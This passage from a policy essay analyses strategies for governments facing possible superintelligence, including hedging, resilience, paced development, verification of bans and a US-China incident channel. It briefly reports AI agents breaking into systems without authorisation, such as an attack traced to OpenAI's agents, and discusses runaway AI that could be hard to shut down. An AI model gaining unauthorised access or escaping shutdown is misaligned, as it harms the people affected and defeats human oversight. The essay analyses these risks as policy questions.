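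Timing is a bigger problem than money. The project would need huge numbers of advanced chips, which at present means buying from Nvidia. The allies would probably be too late to buy the chips if they waited until the United States cut them off, but starting earlier might provoke the restrictions they feared. Brookings describes a draft US letter, reported by Reuters in August 2026, that tells signatories of Pax Silica, an American-led supply-chain agreement, not to join "duplicative initiatives" that conflict with it. The letter seems aimed at a Chinese-led organisation, and it isn't clear whether Washington sent it, but the wording could also cover a joint project between allies.

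A successful project would also add a third competitor to the race. In the Armstrong model, more competitors usually make a disaster more likely. The allies would be safer from American or Chinese domination but might make it more likely that someone loses control of a superintelligence. Because the smaller joint programme that Brookings recommends doesn't aim for the frontier, it avoids this problem but wouldn't protect its members from a superintelligent rival.

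Middle powers could instead press both superpowers to hold back. They have a clearer interest in restraint than either competitor. The less a state could gain from winning, the less risk of losing control it will accept, so a country that can't win should prefer restraint even if the risk is small. An ally of the winner might accept more risk in the hope of sharing the benefits, but it would have to trust the winner to share them.

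These countries need leverage to obtain the restraint they want. They could make access to their equipment, markets or data centres depend on safety commitments, and they would have more influence if they acted together. They would also need to know what each superpower might accept. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* points out that neither has settled what winning the AI race would mean. A government that mainly wants to sell its technology abroad might agree to limits on superintelligence in return for customers, but one that expects a war would be much harder to persuade.

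## Strategies between racing and abstaining

A government that can't tell whether superintelligence is coming has options between racing for it and ignoring it. On its own, it can hedge between several futures or make itself hard to hurt whatever happens. Slowing AI down safely and preventing anyone from building superintelligence are more ambitious, because they require agreement with competitors who might cheat.

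### Eight possible worlds

The best-known case for hedging is a Foreign Affairs essay by Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, and Tal Feldman, a law student who used to build AI systems for the US government. Sullivan and Feldman (2026), in *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that confident AI policies depend on hidden answers to three questions. Will AI accelerate towards superintelligence, or will it be "bounded and jagged", meaning uneven and limited for a long time? Are breakthroughs hard or easy to copy? And is China racing to the frontier, or planning to imitate whatever others build? With two possible answers to each question, there are eight possible worlds:

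| AI progress | Catching up | China | What the United States would face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | Hard | Racing | An arms race to reach and secure the frontier |
| Superintelligence | Hard | Not racing | A period alone at the top, with time to be careful |
| Superintelligence | Easy | Racing | Proliferation, so resilience matters most |
| Superintelligence | Easy | Not racing | A brief lead that others can soon erase |
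| Bounded | Hard | Racing | A long innovation race |
| Bounded | Hard | Not racing | A comfortable lead |
| Bounded | Easy | Racing | A race to spread its technology abroad |
| Bounded | Easy | Not racing | A contest over adoption, as with 5G phone networks |

The worlds in the first and last rows require very different policies. In the arms race, Sullivan and Feldman think Washington might need a new Manhattan Project, chip controls as strict as it can enforce, and strong security for model weights and data centres. It would also have to decide whether to stop others from building superintelligence if it got there first. In the 5G-like world, open models would probably dominate and investment would go where the use of AI earns revenue. A huge secret project would waste money, because rivals could cheaply copy whatever it produced.

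Some policies make sense in both the arms race and the 5G-like world. Sullivan and Feldman's list covers computing power, energy, robotics, advanced manufacturing, basic research, skilled people and close cooperation with allies. For example, a new power station can supply a training run in the arms race or hospitals in the 5G-like world. Risk management is also useful in both, though the main danger would be loss of control in the arms race and misuse in the 5G-like world.

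One proposal is for governments to plan first for the scenario they think most likely, protect themselves against the worst ones, and check which policies they could reverse if they turned out to be wrong. Reversibility is a good reason to be careful about chip exports, because a government can lift a ban in a day but can't easily recover chips that have already been sold.

Hedging isn't always the best choice, as some invented payoffs show:

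| | Arms race | 5G-like world |
|---|---|---|
| **Crash programme to build superintelligence** | 10 | −4 |
| **Adoption only** | −10 | 4 |
| **Hedge** | 4 | 2 |

Let P be the chance of the arms race and 1 − P the chance of the other scenario. The expected values are then 14P − 4 for the crash programme, 4 − 14P for adoption and 2 + 2P for the hedge. The hedge is best if P is between 12.5% and 50%. But the crash programme is worth 10 in an arms race only if it goes well. If the risks of war and loss of control reduced that value to 4, the hedge would beat the crash programme at any P below 100%.

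A bigger problem is that P depends on what the United States does. Sullivan and Feldman expect that China would probably start racing "overnight" if America reached superintelligence. China might start sooner if it saw an American crash programme under way, so a programme started as insurance against an arms race could cause one.

The eight worlds also don't distinguish between a superintelligence that people can control and one they can't. Sullivan and Feldman discuss loss of control, but would add this distinction to the framework only if superintelligence came within reach. That seems late, since governments have to decide earlier whether to pursue it.

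Chinese models are only months behind American ones, and China seems to care more about adoption than about racing. If that continues, the United States is heading for either the 5G-like world or a brief lead in superintelligence. Sullivan and Feldman find the case for holding back somewhat stronger in the brief-lead world, because China wouldn't be pushing hard at the frontier. But they warn that China might be racing in secret.

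### Preparing to ride it out

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, written for RAND, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States aim to avoid disaster whatever path leads to AGI, and keep as many options open as possible. Their strategy tries neither to win the race nor to slow it down.

Frelinger and Mueller take their inspiration from the Cold War, when a country whose nuclear weapons could all be destroyed in a surprise attack had reason to fire first in a crisis. Submarines and hardened silos let a country retaliate after an attack, so it could wait. Frelinger and Mueller want to make the AI ecosystem similarly resilient, so that an attack wouldn't disrupt American progress. They also want the military to develop ways to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons as those weapons change. In practice, this could mean keeping backup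 copies of models at several sites, stockpiling electrical transformers and adopting the decoys and disconnected command systems that Fearon recommends.

This approach is attractive because a country can start without trusting anyone. It would also weaken one motive for racing, because a country that expects to survive a rival's AGI has less reason to accept a high risk of losing control in order to build its own first.

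Resilience is expensive, though. If the four technology giants that planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 had to hold a tenth of that in reserve, $65 billion worth of equipment would sit mostly unused in normal times. Companies are unlikely to pay for this themselves, since much of the benefit would go to the rest of the country. Each backup copy of a model also gives spies another copy to steal.

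Being able to survive an attack also does little to reduce the dangers inside a country. Better network defences might stop a runaway AI from spreading, but data centres built to survive sabotage could be harder to shut down if that AI was already running in them. Resilience would not stop a small group from using AI to seize power either.

Even if the United States only wanted to protect itself, resilience could also frighten rivals, because it would undermine MAIM, the proposed system of deterrence by sabotage. Rivals might worry less if the United States combined resilience with some limit on what it builds.

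### Pacing the frontier together

In September 2026, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination between companies on how fast they advance, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic unilaterally committed to the first step, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match that commitment.

Letting in the evaluators is the easiest step because a company can do it without waiting for its competitors. It could also make coordination easier, since a company is more likely to slow down if someone it trusts can confirm that others have done so. But the companies would have to agree on what to slow. If they only delayed releases, their best models could keep speeding up AI research in private. The companies might also need the government's permission, because agreements between rivals to hold back products generally raise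 concerns under competition law.

One objection is that Amodei still assumes a Chinese lead would be disastrous. If he is right, American companies can safely slow down only by the length of their lead, which is four to eight months. To slow down for longer, they would need China to slow down too. But if both sides slowed by the same amount, China would stay in second place, and the American chip controls that Anthropic supports would help keep it there. Chinese leaders could reasonably see this as a plan to preserve American dominance.

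Amodei may still be right about China, but given this objection, he would have to offer China something in return, such as more chips under supervision or a believable promise that the leader won't use its AI to threaten China's independence. American companies might also lose less by pausing than their short lead suggests, because Chinese companies that distil American models would have fewer new ones to copy.

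Several prominent Chinese experts are against slowing down. DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*, a Turkish news report, covers a Hong Kong forum held after Amodei and Altman published new calls for caution on 30 November. Gao Wen, a member of China's national AI advisory committee, said development matters more than anything else. He would restrict only systems that could exceed their design limits or change their own goals. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese AI strategy institute, wanted AI to have safety standards and compulsory incident reports, as civil aviation does. He didn't want powerful people with a stake in the outcome to set the pace.

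These experts advise the government but don't speak for it. Still, they suggest that China would accept safety rules for particular systems more readily than a general limit on the pace of AI development. The two overlap more than they seem to. Restricting AI that improves itself is a safety measure, because such a system might change its own goals, but it would also slow the part of the race that worries Amodei most.

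### Agreeing on what not to build

Some people want to rule out superintelligence. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (SI is short for "super intelligence", Trump's name for AI) reports that Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, warned in November that it was hard to imagine people staying in control of a superintelligence 1,000 times smarter than they are. Wang had previously urged Congress to beat China. Democratic Representative Yassamin Ansari responded by calling for an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence.

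An American ban wouldn't bind China, so it would probably need a matching Chinese one. If the race is a trust dilemma, both sides would prefer such a deal, provided that verification made each confident enough that the other was complying.

Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman explain why this is so difficult in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020). Inspectors need to see enough to be sure a state isn't cheating, but the more they see, the more they can help its enemies attack it. After the 1991 Gulf War, for example, Iraq had reason to fear that information from weapons inspections would help the United States choose targets. A deal is possible only if each side can safely allow enough access to reassure the other. Coe and Vaynman also find evidence of this problem in the arms competition between the world wars and in the Cold War.

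AI inspectors would face the same trade-off. To check that a data centre wasn't training a forbidden system, they might need to examine its code and training records. A rival could use what the inspectors learned to copy the model or sabotage the data centre.

How much access inspectors need depends partly on how much confidence each side requires. Suppose a government thinks there is a 50% chance that its rival is complying. The inspectors catch a cheat with probability v and never accuse an honest state. If they find nothing, the government's confidence rises to

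1 / (2 − v)

In one of the earlier examples, a country needed to be 80% confident that its rival was holding back before it would do the same, so inspectors would have to catch 75% of cheats. In another, it needed only 56% confidence, so catching about 21% would be enough. Imperfect inspections can therefore support an agreement, but how reliable they must be depends on how much each side fears that the other will win.

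### Would a superintelligence project be easy to check?

In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Vaynman and Tristan Volpe give two tests for whether states can control a technology. The first is how easily inspectors can distinguish its military uses from its civilian ones. If they can't do this from a distance, they have to look more closely. The second is how deeply the technology is integrated into armed forces and the civilian economy, since deeper integration means that a close look reveals more unrelated secrets. By both tests, a missile in a silo is easy to control and hacking software is hard to control, because the software can look like an ordinary security tool and run on almost any computer.

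Katzke and Futerman think countries could agree to control the development of superintelligence. A project to build it would stand out from ordinary AI work, and no army or industry depends on superintelligence, because it doesn't exist yet.

Their argument is strongest for a crash programme. A government that concentrated hundreds of thousands of chips and its best researchers on one project would struggle to hide it, and closing the project wouldn't disrupt any hospitals. Chips also come from very few factories, so inspectors could count many of them before they reached a data centre.

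Superintelligence might instead develop from the general models that companies already sell, and a project of that kind would do badly on both tests. The same data centre could serve office workers in the morning and train the next model at night. That model might be a slightly better assistant or the beginning of an intelligence explosion, and its developers might not know which until they evaluated it. Inspectors would have to look inside commercial systems that banks, laboratories and armed forces already use.

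A limit on training compute would avoid some of these arguments about what a model is for, but the compute needed keeps falling. In 2024, Epoch AI estimated that the compute a language model needs to reach a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, a model that needs 100,000 chips today would need 12,500 in two years and about 1,600 in four. The limit would have to fall too, and would eventually cover clusters that companies use for ordinary work. Limits on narrower research, such as having AI redesign its own training methods, might slow this decline but would be harder to check.

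Katzke and Futerman's claim is therefore most convincing now, while the most capable models still need enormous data centres. An agreement based on compute could gain several years, but it would need regular revision and increasingly intrusive inspections. Aguirre's proposal to replace general systems with narrow tools would face the same difficulty.

### An AI cartel

Vaynman and Volpe have also discussed an "AI cartel", in which the leading powers would cooperate to control who else can get advanced AI. The nearest precedent is nuclear nonproliferation. The United States and the Soviet Union kept their own nuclear weapons and kept competing, but both supported a treaty to stop other countries from getting them.

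Members of a cartel give up less than they would under a ban because they can keep their own systems. The United States and China also share an interest in keeping the most dangerous models away from terrorists. They could secure model weights, track large chip orders and agree not to publish models above a certain level of ability.

China would probably find the last of these hardest to accept, since open-weight models are its main way of spreading its AI abroad. Each member of a cartel is also tempted to sell what the others hold back, so a country that China refused to supply with a model might get one from an American company. Middle powers would have good reason to object, because the cartel would make them more dependent on the two countries they are trying not to depend on. A cartel also wouldn't stop its members from racing each other to superintelligence.

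### What the United States and China have agreed

The United States and China have started with a much more modest step, a first AI dialogue held in September 2026 and led by US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng, according to United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. At the end of Xi's visit to Washington that month, the two governments agreed to continue the talks and set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. The texts quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) are nearly identical, except that the White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and China calls them the "AI Dialogue". China's foreign ministry said it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*.

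An incident channel between the US and China could keep an AI accident from being mistaken for an attack. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese power company, Washington could tell Beijing that the break-in was unintended. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo says unauthorised access by an AI agent is a likely reason to use the channel. Kyle Chan expects it to cover incidents that cause serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

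The channel can work only if governments know what their companies' systems are doing. OpenAI traced the Hugging Face attack to its own agents too late for a warning to have stopped it. Triolo says both governments would first need to require companies to report serious incidents, then agree on which ones to pass on. The receiving government would also have to believe the warning, which it might doubt because a country that had attacked on purpose could claim it was an accident.

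In November, Bessent said he also expected the two countries to share good practices for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). He said they were still establishing the channel. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither side had said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert.

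Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for more coordination on AI safety risks and said AI should always remain under human control. Bessent went further the next day, saying the presidents had agreed that AI shouldn't be "autonomous for major military actions", according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*.

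This promise could reduce the danger of a "flash war", but it is vague and rests on Bessent's account. VOA found no mention of it in any written statement after the meeting. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained how the promise would work or how anyone would monitor compliance. In the Czech article *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, Volny asks whether a commander could approve a whole operation at once or would have to confirm every strike. If a single approval is enough, the fighting could still escalate at machine speed. Biden and Xi made a narrower promise in November 2024, that humans would control decisions about using nuclear weapons.

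Before the second round of the dialogue, scheduled for 27 November, the two governments had announced plans to warn each other and compare testing methods, but no inspections or limits on training. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that September's results might already be close to the most the relationship could support. He said cooperation is harder because China is near enough to the frontier to think it can catch up.

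Trump and Xi are expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. A useful next step would be for officials to rehearse a warning about an imaginary incident, including whom to call, what to reveal and how quickly to respond. They could do this without allowing inspectors into data centres.
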